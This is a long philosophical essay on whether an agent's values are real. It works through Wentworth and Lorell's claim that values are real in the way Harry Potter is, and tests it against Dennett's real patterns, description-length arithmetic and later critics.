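# Whether an agent's values are real in the way fictional characters are real

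## What it means to ask whether an agent's values are real

People sometimes decide that one of their beliefs about what matters to them was wrong. A woman tries a pursuit she thought she wanted and finds it dull. A man who chased a goal for years now attributes the chase to a social script. Someone else winces at what she took, as a teenager, to be the highest purpose of human life. Each of them admits a mistake, and a mistake has to be about something. A tourist who misjudges the height of a tower is wrong about the tower, but it is much less clear what the woman who found her pursuit dull was wrong about, since nobody can point to an object that her belief failed to match.

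The remarks are modeled on examples in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, an essay by John Wentworth and David Lorell, two researchers who write about the theory of agents. (An agent is anything that pursues goals: a person, an animal, perhaps a machine.) They draw attention to the wording. The woman says she had a false belief about what she wanted, not that an urge came and went. Wentworth and Lorell take such talk as strong evidence that people carry something like a map of their own values and correct it as they learn more. That inference seems sound, but it does not yet show that the values on the map exist. As the same essay warns, a sufficiently confused person can hold beliefs about where his dog is when he has no dog.

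Psychology offers a more modest reading of the woman's mistake. Gilbert and Wilson (2006), in *Miswanting*, define wanting as a prediction of liking, so that to want a doughnut is to expect that eating it will make one feel better. On that definition, she mispredicted her own feelings, and we can explain her mistake by referring only to those feelings and her prediction of them. Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in *Affective forecasting*, report that people often overestimate how strongly and for how long they will react to an event, partly because they forget how much else will occupy their minds. This reading fits the dull pastime much better than it fits the man with the social script, who may have enjoyed pursuing his goal throughout and still conclude that it was never his own.

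### Three uses of the word "values"

The question is difficult partly because "values" can mean different things. It can mean what is good or right as such. If cruelty is wrong in this sense, it would still be wrong in a world where everybody enjoyed it. The word can also mean what a community teaches its members to value, such as sharing toys or respecting one's elders, or what a particular agent actually values, which need not be good or respectable.

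Wentworth (2025), in *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, writes mostly about how what communities teach differs from what people value. He says he learned about goodness from parents, teachers, religious figures, books and films, not by consulting his own longings. One of his main examples is a gay man in a society that condemns men's attraction to men. The teaching seldom removes the attraction, though it often adds shame. Wentworth calls the teaching itself "goodness", which a moral realist (someone who thinks that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone feels) will not accept. One reader pointed out that for a realist, goodness is a quality independent of anyone's state of mind.

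The question of whether an agent's values are real is about what the agent values, that is, whatever its beliefs about its own values are about. We can set aside goodness, in both senses, at least to begin with. A sadist may be right that he values tormenting animals, but that would not settle whether tormenting animals is good.

The distinctions between an agent's own values, other people's values and what is good as such are not sharp. Another reader of Wentworth's essay describes a 12-year-old girl who loves a style of dress because older teenagers and her favourite celebrities wear it. She took the taste from other people, but she would feel insulted if anyone told her that it was not hers. Wentworth answers that the style is among her values if the thought of it makes her long for it for its own sake, but not if she mostly feels anxious about whether others like her. So the origin of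 a value does not determine whose value it is. The distinction between what agents value and what is good as such can also blur. The philosopher David Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (1999) defines a value, roughly, as something that we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. If he is right, facts about what is good as such reduce to facts about human psychology, though people can still be wrong about them.

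One reader told Wentworth that "desires" would be closer to everyday usage than "values", and another that philosophers nearly always use "values" to mean ethical principles. Wentworth concedes much of this. He describes the term in *The ambiguity of "human values" is a feature, not a bug* as a deliberately underdefined placeholder for something he cannot yet explain well, and in the 2025 essay he allows that values may not be "A Thing at all". So we can't assume from the outset that the word refers to one thing.

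### What an agent says, chooses and enjoys

Researchers can record what an agent says it prefers, what it chooses, and what gives it pleasure. Wentworth and Lorell treat these as useful proxies for the agent's values that can fail even in daily life.

The teenager with a theory of life's highest purpose was presumably sincere, and a questionnaire she answered honestly would have recorded the theory as her view. She later said the view was mistaken. A sceptic can fairly reply that this later account is only another statement, and ask why it should outrank the earlier one. But if a person says one thing at sixteen and the opposite at forty, and insists that nothing changed except her knowledge of herself, she cannot have been right both times. At least one of her statements did not match her values, if she has any.

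Economists have often preferred to look at choices. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice and dropping mental states altogether, though most economists have not gone that far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) illustrates one difficulty with an example. Erna, a dinner guest, can have the last apple in the basket or no dessert. She takes nothing, out of politeness. Had the basket also held an orange, she would have taken the apple. The example is meant to challenge the rule that an option chosen from a larger set should also be chosen from a smaller set that contains it, but it counts equally against inferring values from behaviour. An observer who saw only the dinner with the single apple would conclude that Erna prefers no dessert to an apple. A defender of the method can redescribe the options and say that Erna turned down *the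 last apple* because she values good manners. This makes her choice fit her values, but it depends on how she saw the apple, which the observer could not infer from the choice.

Pleasure is an unreliable guide to a person's values for a different reason. A reader of Wentworth's essay values helping sick friends, and endorses that value on reflection, but the thought of buying a friend's groceries and driving them over brings no joy and mostly feels annoying. This counts against Wentworth's suggestion that people find their values by noticing which imagined things feel "yummy". It counts less against his view of what values are, because he told another reader that values are closer to the things in the world that trigger such feelings, and definitely not the feelings themselves.

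These indicators conflict more sharply in an experiment described in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024). Cocaine users could press either of two buttons. On one day, one button delivered a very low dose of cocaine and the other delivered saline. The dose was too weak to produce any pleasure, arousal, or detectable effect on the heart and circulation, and the users said that both buttons were worthless. Yet they pressed the cocaine button more often, while many insisted that they had sampled the two equally. Robinson and Berridge interpret this as "wanting" without conscious desire or pleasure. It would be odd to say that the users had discovered that they valued the low-dose button, and odder still to say that their choices had revealed a value they were too ignorant to report.

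How far the result applies to ordinary life is uncertain. A 2025 review, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, holds that wanting normally depends on the reward value of the thing wanted, and that wanting and liking separate mainly when something, such as an addictive drug, interferes with the brain's dopamine systems. Erna and the reluctant shopper are better evidence about healthy people, but they are anecdotes.

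### Symbols, hidden quantities and rewards

A symbol stands for something else, called its referent. The referent of the word "Everest" is a mountain. The imaginary dog-owner's belief has no referent, although the belief itself exists in his head. Wentworth and Lorell build on this difference between a belief and its referent in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024). They argue that beliefs about values refer to something definite that, like the boy in the novels, is not a physical object.

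A latent variable is a quantity in a model that is not observed directly but inferred from data it helps to predict. For example, a teacher cannot see a pupil's skill at arithmetic, but she can infer it from the pupil's right and wrong answers and use it to predict how the next test will go. Values might be latent variables in this sense, with feelings and choices as the data. Whether that would make them real is disputed, and economists and philosophers have had the same dispute about preferences. Behaviourists regard preferences as merely redescriptions of what people do. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the opposite view, that preferences are as real as electrons, which physicists cannot observe directly either.

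A reward signal is a signal in the brain, or in a learning machine, that marks something as better or worse and drives learning. For example, a person who gets a mouthful of sour milk sniffs the carton next time. In the brain, pursuing something and enjoying it depend on partly separate mechanisms. Neuroscientists long held that the chemical dopamine carried both the reward signal and pleasure, but Robinson and Berridge recount why they gave up that idea. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in two reward-related brain regions never ate or drank of their own accord, but when experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as normal rats do. Anyone who says that people learn their values from "reward" therefore needs to say which signal they mean.

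The is–ought gap is the apparent impossibility of deriving how things should be from facts about how they are. For example, the fact that a train leaves at nine does not entail that anyone should be on it. In Wentworth and Lorell's rough statement of the problem, an agent could pursue any values, whatever the world outside it is like, so it is hard to see where evidence about values could come from. Claims about what an agent values are easy to confuse with claims about what it should do. "Ana values solitude" describes Ana, so evidence about her might support it in the ordinary way, but no amount of that evidence obviously establishes that Ana should seek solitude.

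### Three questions and four possible answers

An agent's estimate of its values is what it currently believes them to be, and this belief may be mistaken. Asking whether the values are real means asking at least three questions: whether there is anything that the agent is estimating, what kind of thing it is if so, and whether it gives anyone a reason to act. Someone could answer yes to the first and no to the third, by accepting that a sadist really does value cruelty but denying that this gives him any reason to be cruel.

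An agent's values could be states of its brain, which the agent can misjudge. They could be a pattern in how the agent acts, thinks and feels, much as a climate is a pattern in the weather. They could resemble fictional characters, about whom readers can be right or wrong even though no such person exists. Or there could be nothing to be right or wrong about, and someone who says she was wrong about what she wanted would be speaking figuratively.

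The choice among these answers affects who counts as mistaken about their own values. Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, imagine Barak, who for years worked at his relationship with Abby, shared her joys and troubles, and gave her needs special weight. Then he becomes severely depressed and does almost none of this. Asked whether he values the partnership, he sincerely says yes. On what Jahn and Beck call the layer-account, valuing is an underlying mental state that represents something as valuable, so Barak may well be right. On their surface-account, valuing consists in tendencies to act, feel and deliberate in certain ways, and Barak is wrong because he has lost nearly all of them.

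The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel leans toward identifying values with surface patterns in how a person lives. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* he writes that to value one's marriage is fundamentally "to live a certain way", and that being ready to say so is only part of that. His earlier *Desiring, Valuing, and Believing Good* (2012) places valuing between believing a thing good and desiring it, with no sharp line on either side. Francesco Guala seeks a middle ground in the parallel debate over economic preferences. He takes preferences to be dispositions that depend on an agent's beliefs and that quite different inner mechanisms could produce.

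A surface theorist could defend Barak's claim by saying that depression only masks his dispositions, which would return if it lifted. Jahn and Beck reply that a disposition to put Abby first differs from a disposition to put her first *when not depressed*, and that Barak has lost the first, which is the one that matters for valuing. They admit that surface theorists may disagree about which dispositions matter.

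## The argument that values are real as Harry Potter is real

Wentworth and Lorell deny that a person's values are part of the physical world, as they would be if they were states of the brain or patterns in how the person lives. They wrote *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* in October 2024, largely in response to comments on their essay from the month before. A reader had asked about treating values as a cause of rewards, and Lorell suspected that the reader was really asking what such values "correspond to out in the world, if anything".

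The argument starts with an invented object. A television shows a video of something bizarre and unfamiliar, called a squirgle. Someone wrote a program just to generate this video, so no camera ever filmed a squirgle. Viewers can still recognise the squirgle when it comes back into view. They can predict that a shiny spot on it will still be there later, and discover a scratch they had missed.

Wentworth and Lorell attribute this to the consistency of the pictures. Listing the colour of every dot in every frame of the video would take far more space than describing one object once and then noting how it turns and how the light falls on it. The shorter description works only because the frames fit together as views of a single object. If the screen showed random flicker, there would be no squirgle to describe.

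Wentworth and Lorell treat Harry Potter in the same way. The books and films contain a lot of text and imagery, and anyone who takes it all to depict one boy can predict much of it. A reader who has finished three of the novels can use what she knows about Harry to guess what he will do in the fourth, and she can learn more about him by reading it. Wentworth and Lorell call him fictional because people can see him only through "metaphorical TV screens", which include printed pages. They add that the story has a much richer causal structure than the pages do. In the story, a threat frightens Harry and his fear makes him run, but the lines of print describing these events don't cause one another.

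In the case of values, the screen is the reward signal in a person's brain. Suppose that Ana's brain marks a cancelled party as better than expected, a crowded room as worse and a walk alone as better. "Ana values solitude" covers all of these and predicts how her brain will respond to a weekend by herself. Wentworth and Lorell think that a great many of a person's rewards can be summarised like this, as if one consistent valuation had generated them. (A valuation assigns things a degree of goodness or badness for that person.)

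They do not number their steps, but their argument comes down to five premises:

1. People have beliefs about their own values, and these beliefs behave much like their other beliefs.
2. A person's values are, by definition, whatever those beliefs are about.
3. Something that people know through depictions exists to exactly the extent that it gives a compact description of those depictions.
4. A person's reward signals have such a description, as the output of one consistent valuation.
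5. What the reward signals depict is not a thing in the physical world.

The conclusion is that, to the extent that premise 4 is true of a person, that person's values are something definite that they can learn about and be wrong about, but not a physical object.

Premises 1 and 2 define the question. The claim that anything exists depends entirely on premises 3 and 4, and premise 5 is the reason for calling what exists fictional. Someone who rejected only premise 5 could still hold that values are real, but without the comparison to Harry Potter. None of the premises implies that anyone ought to pursue what they value.

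### What the definition can and cannot establish

In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, Wentworth and Lorell support premise 1 by distinguishing learning from learning *about* something. A system can learn to adapt its behaviour to its surroundings without having any internal picture of them. A scientist, by contrast, has symbols in her head that stand for things, and she revises the symbols to fit the things better. Wentworth and Lorell think people learn about their values in the scientist's way.

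A reader questioned this in a comment on Wentworth's 2025 essay *What Is the Alignment Problem?* The reader suspects that when people say they thought they wanted something but in hindsight didn't, they usually hadn't worked out whether to want it until later. That would be closer to making up their minds than to correcting a mistake. This is plausible for a man who has never considered whether he wants children and then decides against having them, but less so for the woman who tried a pursuit she thought she wanted and found it dull, because she had made a prediction that failed. Premise 1 requires only that cases like hers are common.

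Premise 2 is unusual. A reader asked whether "my values" meant what I really want, what is in my best interest, or what I would have wanted had I known the consequences. One of the two authors replied that this was roughly the right direction, but that they define values as the things that "beliefs about values" are beliefs about, which he acknowledged was "kind of a backwards/twisty definition". Similarly, a detective can use "the thief" to mean whoever took the painting, and ask how tall the thief is before she has a suspect. But her definition does not guarantee that there is a thief, since the owner may have left the painting in the attic.

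Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, and they could have defined it as whatever leaves a material when it burns. Their beliefs about phlogiston behaved like other beliefs. They argued about its properties and revised their views when experiments contradicted them, and some proposed that it had negative weight to explain why metals get heavier when they burn. Lavoisier explained the extra weight by saying that the metal takes in oxygen from the air, and no substance was left that did what phlogiston was supposed to do. So premises 1 and 2 could both be true of values even if values did not exist.

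Wentworth and Lorell do not claim otherwise. They say the definition lets us ask in what sense values exist, and they answer by appealing to compact description. This makes the argument depend heavily on premise 3, because the phlogiston theory also tied together many observations about burning and rusting.

Wentworth's later *Human Values ≠ Goodness* is in some tension with premise 2. In it, he warns that "we do not get to choose the definitions of commonly used words" and suggests checking an argument by replacing the defined word with a made-up one wherever the speaker uses it. If we replace "values" with "bixes" in the five premises, the argument still works, but its conclusion is that people have bixes. This leaves open whether bixes are what people ordinarily call their values.

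A reader commenting on *What Is the Alignment Problem?* repeats the complaint that "desires" would be the better word and gives examples. A person with an itchy nose desires to scratch it but would hardly call scratching one of her values. Someone who stays in bed past the alarm, and will have to walk to work in the rain as a result, has some desire to stay there but would probably deny that doing so accords with his values. The reader proposes that people value a thing when they are motivated both by it and by the thought of themselves pursuing it. The reply was that desires have more to do with immediate rewards, while values are what the brain takes to be the source of those rewards, perhaps many steps back. On that view, scratching an itch is a value, though not a very important one. Wentworth has since conceded, in *The ambiguity of "human values" is a feature, not a bug*, that objections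 from the researcher Steve Byrnes make a "pretty compelling" case that his account isn't fully right yet.

The dispute exposes a gap in the argument. The choice of word alone would matter little here, since desires could be real in the way Harry Potter is. The gap is between premise 2, which identifies values through a person's beliefs, and premise 4, which identifies them through the person's rewards. If people's beliefs about their values concern only what they endorse, while the best summary of their rewards also includes itches and warm pillows, the two premises are about different things. Wentworth and Lorell connect them through their earlier proposal that people learn about their values *from* reward, so the argument needs that proposal as well as the five premises.

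Another reader tested the connection with a thought experiment in which your brain loses all its reward signals, so that nothing excites or disgusts you, but you have a device that can program new ones. You might use it to restore your old pleasure in solving problems. The reader's intuition is that you would still have values and would be using them to choose your rewards, just as Harry Potter could live on if all the books were lost. The reply was an analogy with a messaging app that keeps its users' messages in a database, with a second copy in a faster but less stable store. If the database is wiped, the engineers can refill it from the copy, but the database is still the authoritative record in normal operation. Similarly, a person deprived of rewards could work for a while from stored estimates of what is valuable. The analogy describes the claim fairly but gives it little support,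 because engineers know which record is authoritative from having designed the system that way, and nobody has made that decision for the brain.

### Where the sceptic could be right

A sceptic may say that people's estimates of their own values are not estimates of anything. Wentworth and Lorell reply that she will find it much harder to predict or compress a person's reward signals without a concept that serves the same purpose as "this person's values". They concede that this is an empirical claim, and that the sceptic "would be entirely correct" if human reward signals turn out not to compress well in this way. They cite no measurements of reward signals, so the essay gives a condition under which values would exist but does not show that people meet it.

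The later essay, *What Is the Alignment Problem?*, illustrates what failure would look like with the example of a farmer who wants his newest hen to be third in the flock's pecking order. This goal makes sense because hens form something close to a line, in which each hen pecks only those below her. If the flock were full of circles, in which one hen pecks a second, the second pecks a third and the third pecks the first, there would be no third place for the new hen to take. The goal would still make sense if there were only a few circles. Likewise, a few rewards that fit no consistent valuation would not show that a person has no values.

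The words "to exactly the extent" also make existence a matter of degree. If a person's rewards fit a single valuation only loosely, that person's values would exist only partly. It is odd to say that a boy or a squirgle partly exists, but less odd to say it of a pecking order. People may disagree about whether a compact description is a good test of existence, and about whether human rewards are consistent enough to pass it.

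### Symbols without a referent

In a footnote, Wentworth and Lorell answer the objection that there is something physical behind Harry Potter, namely the books or a pattern in J. K. Rowling's brain, just as there is a real television behind the squirgle. They say that the ink, the lit screen and the pattern in Rowling's brain are physical symbols, but that these symbols have no referent in the physical world. Harry has a scar on his forehead, for example, and no page or brain pattern has a forehead. They argue that the symbols still represent something, because beliefs about Harry help people predict the symbols. Applied to values, this means that reward signals and a person's beliefs about her values are events in the brain, but her values are neither the signals nor the beliefs.

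One reader was surprised that the essay never mentions authors, and suggested that evolution, working through the genome and the nervous system, is the author of human values. The reply was that the Harry in Rowling's head can differ from the Harry in the books. This difference is usually small for a novel but probably much larger for evolution, and a person's values are what the reward signals actually depict, whatever evolution "intended". Some philosophers would reject this answer because they hold that a symbol means whatever some process shaped it to represent. On their view, if Rowling chose her words to represent the Harry in her head, the books depict that Harry.

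The footnote also repairs a weakness in the main text, where Wentworth and Lorell explain "fictional" as meaning that people can see a thing only through a screen. This explanation is not enough, because astronomers know a distant star only through telescope images, and the star is not fictional. Images of the star have a referent and images of Harry Potter do not, so the claim that values are fictional rests entirely on premise 5.

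The other premises give little support to the claim that values do not represent a physical thing. A viewer cannot tell from the pictures of the squirgle whether a program generated them or someone filmed a very strange object, and the pictures compress equally well in both cases. We know that the squirgle has no referent because Wentworth and Lorell stipulate it, and that Harry has none because Rowling made him up. Nothing comparable settles the question for values, and Wentworth and Lorell simply assert the claim. A month earlier, they had described a human's values as internal to the mind, "a high-level cognitive structure", which sounds like something a neuroscientist might look for. Where in thought values might be located is also debated. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz, 2024) argues that it is incomplete to identify value with the brain's estimates of how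 useful actions are or how rewarding outcomes are.

Another reader distinguished three claims the essay might be making: that values match something made of atoms, that they match something in another domain (such as mathematics or the world of the novels), or only that the concept of values helps people predict what they will sense next. This reader thought the essay argues only for the claim about prediction, although the word "real" suggests the first claim and the comparison with Harry Potter suggests the second.

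Someone defending the essay replied with an example about temperature. In a simple model of a gas, the velocities of the particles follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a variance proportional to the temperature *T*. Even an observer who knew every velocity could only estimate *T*. With *N* independent velocities, the uncertainty is roughly *T*√(2/*N*), which is about 4.5 per cent of *T* for a thousand velocities and 0.14 per cent for a million. The model contains nothing else to observe, so some uncertainty always remains. But we can imagine a fictional world in which anyone could look *T* up, such as a computer program that stores *T* and generates the velocities from it. The defender concluded that every latent variable can be interpreted in this way.

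This makes the comparison with Harry Potter coherent but weaker. If temperature is fictional in the same sense as values, then calling values fictional doesn't distinguish them from ordinary quantities in physics, or give us a reason to think they are less real.

### Values as a summary of rewards

Some people who like the argument misread it. One reader agreed with what he took to be its main claim, and said he was surer than ever that values are labels people invent afterwards to explain their behaviour. The reply was, "that is not a claim this post is making." According to Wentworth and Lorell, values summarise a person's *rewards*, not their behaviour.

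The two readings give different answers about actual people. A man who is almost completely paralysed does very little, so a summary of his behaviour would be short and would leave out most of what matters to him. His brain may still mark a daughter's visit as good and a cancelled one as bad, and on Wentworth and Lorell's view he could have as many values as he had before. If two women go to church every Sunday, one because the service moves her and the other because she dreads gossip, their reward signals differ even though their Sunday mornings look the same from outside.

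The word "afterwards" is wrong too. The reply gives a rough picture in which people choose the action with the highest expected value, averaging over their uncertainty about what they value. Suppose someone offers Ana a month alone in a cabin. The month is worth 10 to her if she really values solitude and −4 if she is merely tired of her current friends. If she is 70 per cent confident that she values solitude, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 4 = 5.8, and she should accept. At 20 per cent it is −1.2, and she should stay at home. Her estimate of her values therefore affects her choice before there is any behaviour to explain.

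## Whether shortening a description shows that something exists

Wentworth and Lorell's third premise, that a thing known through depictions exists to exactly the extent that it allows a compact description of them, resembles an older idea about beliefs. According to the philosopher of physics David Wallace, that idea was a response to a dilemma in which beliefs either are concrete things, such as bits of neural tissue, or don't exist and have no place in a science of the mind. Daniel Dennett looked for a middle position in *Real Patterns* (1991). He proposed that beliefs are real in the way that a regularity in data is real, and that data contain a regularity whenever a shorter description can replace the full list of data points.

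### Centres of gravity and lost socks

Dennett had long compared beliefs to centres of gravity. An object's centre of gravity is the point through which its whole weight can be treated as acting. It isn't a part of the object, and in a ring it lies in the empty middle. Two critics of the comparison disagreed about whether centres of gravity are real. Peter Smith thought they were obviously useful fictions, because the earth and the moon are not really two points pulling on each other. Fred Dretske thought they were obviously real, because the pulls on all the parts of the moon add up to a single force that acts through a point.

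Dennett replied that such points are easy to define. He defined his "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity, and anyone who believes in abstract points should believe in it too. But it is useless, whereas an engineer who knows a lorry's centre of gravity can work out how sharp a bend will tip the lorry over. Dennett suggested that when we call centres of gravity real, we mean that they are good abstract objects, which help us to represent real forces.

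He made this more exact with six pictures, called frames, each with 900 black or white dots in ten rows of ninety. The same program printed all six. It alternated ten black dots with ten white ones to make five vertical bars, then added noise by changing some of the dots at random. In the cleanest frame the bars are almost perfect. Two others have 25 per cent noise, and the bars are still visible. The noisiest frame looks like pure static.

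The crudest way to send a frame is to list its dots one by one, which takes 900 bits. Dennett calls this list the bit map. For the cleanest frame, a sender can state the rule for the bars and list a few exceptions, which takes far less space. For the noisiest frame, listing the exceptions takes up all the space that the rule saves. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is "more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone can concoct it".

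He thinks beliefs and desires pass this test. If you throw a brick at someone, you can predict that he will duck, because he will see it coming and won't want it to hit him. Nobody could make that prediction by tracing light from the brick to his eye and chemical signals from nerve to nerve.

Dennett calls this view mild realism, and he places it between those of two other philosophers. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern in people's behaviour also shows up, more cleanly, as structures in the brain. Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a much better pattern, after which people would stop talking about beliefs. Dennett thinks both views go beyond the evidence. Order in behaviour could come from many small causes, just as a bird's wing can work by the principles of aerodynamics although the bird contains no statement of them.

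His patterns are in what people do and are disposed to do, while Wentworth and Lorell's are in reward signals. Their tests are nearly the same, so objections to his usually apply to theirs.

### Counting the bits

A description that leaves out the exceptions can always look short, so a fair comparison has to include them. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*, uses a standard measure from statistics:

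description length = L(M) + L(D | M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to state a model. L(D | M) is the number needed to state the data to someone who already has the model. The best model has the smallest sum of the two. A very simple model may leave a long list of errors, and a model that makes no errors may be as long as the data.

Suppose that Ana's brain has produced 1,000 reward signals, each either good or bad. Listing them takes 1,000 bits. Suppose also that a valuation, which takes 100 bits to state, correctly predicts 90 per cent of them. Someone who has the valuation needs to be told only where it fails. With an efficient code, this takes about −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits per reward, or 469 bits for all 1,000. The total is 100 + 469 = 569 bits, which is less than the list takes, so the valuation describes a real pattern by Dennett's criterion. A valuation of the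 same length that predicts only 50 per cent saves nothing on the rewards, so the total is 1,100 bits, 100 more than the list alone.

With 1,000 rewards, a valuation breaks even if it predicts about 68 per cent of them. With 10,000, it needs to predict only about 56 per cent, because the 100 bits needed to state the valuation are spread over more data. Few people would say they knew what Ana valued if they could predict her reactions only 56 times in 100. The test is therefore easy to pass when there is a lot of data, and how many bits a valuation saves matters more than whether it passes. Wentworth and Lorell's wording allows for this, since they treat existence as a matter of degree.

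Beating the bit map is also weak evidence for values because a description can do it without mentioning anything the agent values. Suppose that Ana is a cheerful person and 800 of her 1,000 rewards are good. Stating that four in five are good takes only a few bits and brings the total down to roughly 730 bits. A valuation has to beat that figure too, and Ana's does so with a total of 569 bits.

In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell in effect accept this stricter test. Their reply to the sceptic compares a valuation with whatever other descriptions she might use, not only with a list. Suñé and Martínez (2021), in *Real Patterns and Indispensability*, base their criterion for real patterns on a related mathematical idea, the length of the shortest program that produces some data given other information. For Ana, we could ask how many bits her valuation still saves once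 we know that she is cheerful and sleeps badly.

### The choice of language

The number of bits in a description depends on the language it is written in. Dennett lists the exceptions in a frame by number, and each number up to 900 takes about ten bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, there are 225 exceptions, and listing them takes about 2,250 bits, far more than the 900 in the bit map. A more efficient code can record the same exceptions in about 730 bits. The bars are equally visible whichever code the sender uses, so the criterion has to concern the best description available.

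The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces them. As Gładziejewski points out, no general procedure can compute it. A researcher can prove that some data contain a pattern by producing a short description, but if she finds none, she may have missed one. Dennett admits, for example, that the noise in his noisiest frame is only pseudo-random, and that a computer's generator of "random" numbers is itself a small routine that takes few bits to describe. Someone who had the routine and its starting number could probably describe the noise very briefly. So a sceptic about values who wants to show that human rewards fit no consistent valuation can only rule out one family of valuations after another.

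Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the programming language. We could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for "Ana values solitude", or for some absurd theory about Ana. Dennett considers a similar trick, in which the sender names each frame and transmits only the name, such as "F". He answers that the system must be able to name every possible 900-dot frame, so the names will be as long as the bit map.

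This answer doesn't quite work. A code could use a lone 0 to mean frame F, the static, and a 1 followed by 900 more bits to mean whatever frame those bits spell out. This code can transmit any frame. It shortens the description of F to a single bit and makes every other frame's description one bit longer.

To prevent the trick, we have to choose the language before looking at the data. Ana's valuation saves 431 bits. A code chosen in advance can shorten at most one in 2⁴³¹ of all possible 1,000-bit sequences by that much or more, so if her rewards were coin tosses, a saving of this size would practically never occur.

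The choice of language also matters less as the data grow. The shortest programs for the same data in any two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program in one language can always begin with a translator for the other. A 2,000-bit translator could wipe out a saving of 431 bits on 1,000 rewards, but it would make almost no difference to the roughly 531,000 bits that the same valuation would save on a million. So the objection is serious when someone infers a person's values from a few weeks of her life, but it weakens as a consistent record grows longer.

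Dennett accepts a milder kind of dependence on the observer. If someone cut a frame into groups of four dots and wrote each group as a single character, nobody looking at the characters would notice the bars. Creatures with other senses might notice regularities that people miss, but he says those patterns "would be there all along".

### Too many patterns

Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple rule and puts up with many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise and uses a complicated rule with fewer errors. Both make money, and Dennett says both patterns are real. He accepts that even two conflicting accounts of one person's beliefs and desires could do equally well.

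McAllister (2026) argues in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that this generosity has no natural limit. We can write any set of data as the sum of any pattern we like and whatever is left over. Scientists do this routinely. In measurements of sea height, oceanographers find an overall bulge, about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, which they attribute to the earth's rotation. They also find broad hills and valleys, with the sea about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, which they attribute to uneven mass inside the earth. At the Panama Canal, the Pacific end is about 0.2 metres higher than the Atlantic end because of factors such as tides, currents and wind. Anyone studying one of these patterns treats the others as noise.

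McAllister takes a pattern to be real if it is evidence of some structure in the world, and he argues that we can't use compression to identify which patterns are real. To apply his argument to Ana, suppose that her love of solitude shapes her rewards, and that the rule "good on even-numbered dates" fits them slightly by accident. In an ordinary month, her love of solitude gives the shorter description. But if toothache and noisy neighbours spoil her time alone one month, and pleasant surprises happen to fall on even dates, the rule about dates may give the shorter description, although her love of solitude is just as strong. McAllister concludes that how well a pattern compresses data depends partly on the noise, which has nothing to do with whether the pattern has a cause of its own.

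He thinks all patterns are real, because every component of the data, including the part a scientist throws away, must have some set of causes. For example, astronomers studying starlight used to ignore the marks left by ozone in the earth's atmosphere. R. Elizabeth Griffin later used those marks to study how ozone levels changed during the twentieth century.

Wentworth and Lorell couldn't use this to support their view. If every pattern is real, then Ana's values are real, but so is a randomly chosen valuation that predicts half of her rewards. It would then make no sense for them to admit, as they do, that the sceptic could turn out to be right.

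McAllister's argument does not seem to me to establish so much, because somebody has to arrange the other causes carefully so that the silly rule wins. It shows that a short or unusual stretch of data can mislead. If even dates went on bringing Ana good things for twenty years, we would start looking for an explanation. McAllister also objects that any limit on noise, such as 10 per cent, would be a convention and could not determine what exists. But the 68 per cent that Ana's valuation must reach is not a convention in that sense, because once the language is fixed, it follows from the length of the valuation and the number of rewards. McAllister is more convincing in denying that a good compression identifies its own cause. The squirgle's pictures, for example, compress well although no squirgle produced them.

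Other philosophers have tried to limit the number of real patterns. James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed in 2007 that a real pattern must support predictions about things not yet observed, and that no simpler real pattern may support the same predictions. McAllister objects that this allows at most one real pattern in each set of data, and that they give no reason to expect only one. The height of the sea suggests that he is right, at least if he reads their definition correctly.

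Tyler Millhouse raises a different difficulty in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2021). Dennett notes that a high-level model, such as an account of someone's beliefs, is much simpler than a fine-grained one, and he treats it as a compressed version of the fine-grained behaviour. Millhouse argues that how data scientists work in practice undermines this interpretation. For example, "Ana values solitude" may let us predict that a party will feel bad to her, but nobody could recover the activity of her nerve cells from it, so it is not a compressed record of that activity.

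Wentworth and Lorell can avoid this problem by using only reward signals as the data, which a valuation is supposed to reproduce apart from the listed errors. They would then have to avoid drawing conclusions about what goes on inside the brain. Two computer programs can alphabetize the same names by different steps, and a short description of their results doesn't reveal the steps. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary of Millhouse's later work, he considers compressibility insufficient by itself. He would also ask how hard it is to interpret the physical system as having the pattern, and he counts a pattern as well established when a short program can do the interpreting.

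### Useful descriptions of things that don't exist

Some descriptions are useful even though everyone knows they are false. Dennett himself mentions economists who treat people in a market as perfectly rational and informed. The assumption may help to predict prices, and so to compress price data, but no such people exist. Helping to compress data is therefore not enough to show that something exists.

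A defender of Dennett can reasonably answer that the prices do follow a pattern, and that the pattern is what exists. But the same reasoning supports only the more modest conclusion that Ana's rewards follow a pattern, as if a single valuation had generated them. A sceptic could accept this and still deny that Ana has values, just as she denies that there are perfectly informed traders.

A reply to a comment on *We Don't Know Our Own Values* makes a similar distinction. Someone who says he is learning about a thing implies that there is a fact to learn, but whether that fact exists is a separate question from whether he believes it does or models the world as though it did. Wentworth and Lorell meant the compression test to settle whether the fact exists, but whether it can do so depends on what they mean by "real".

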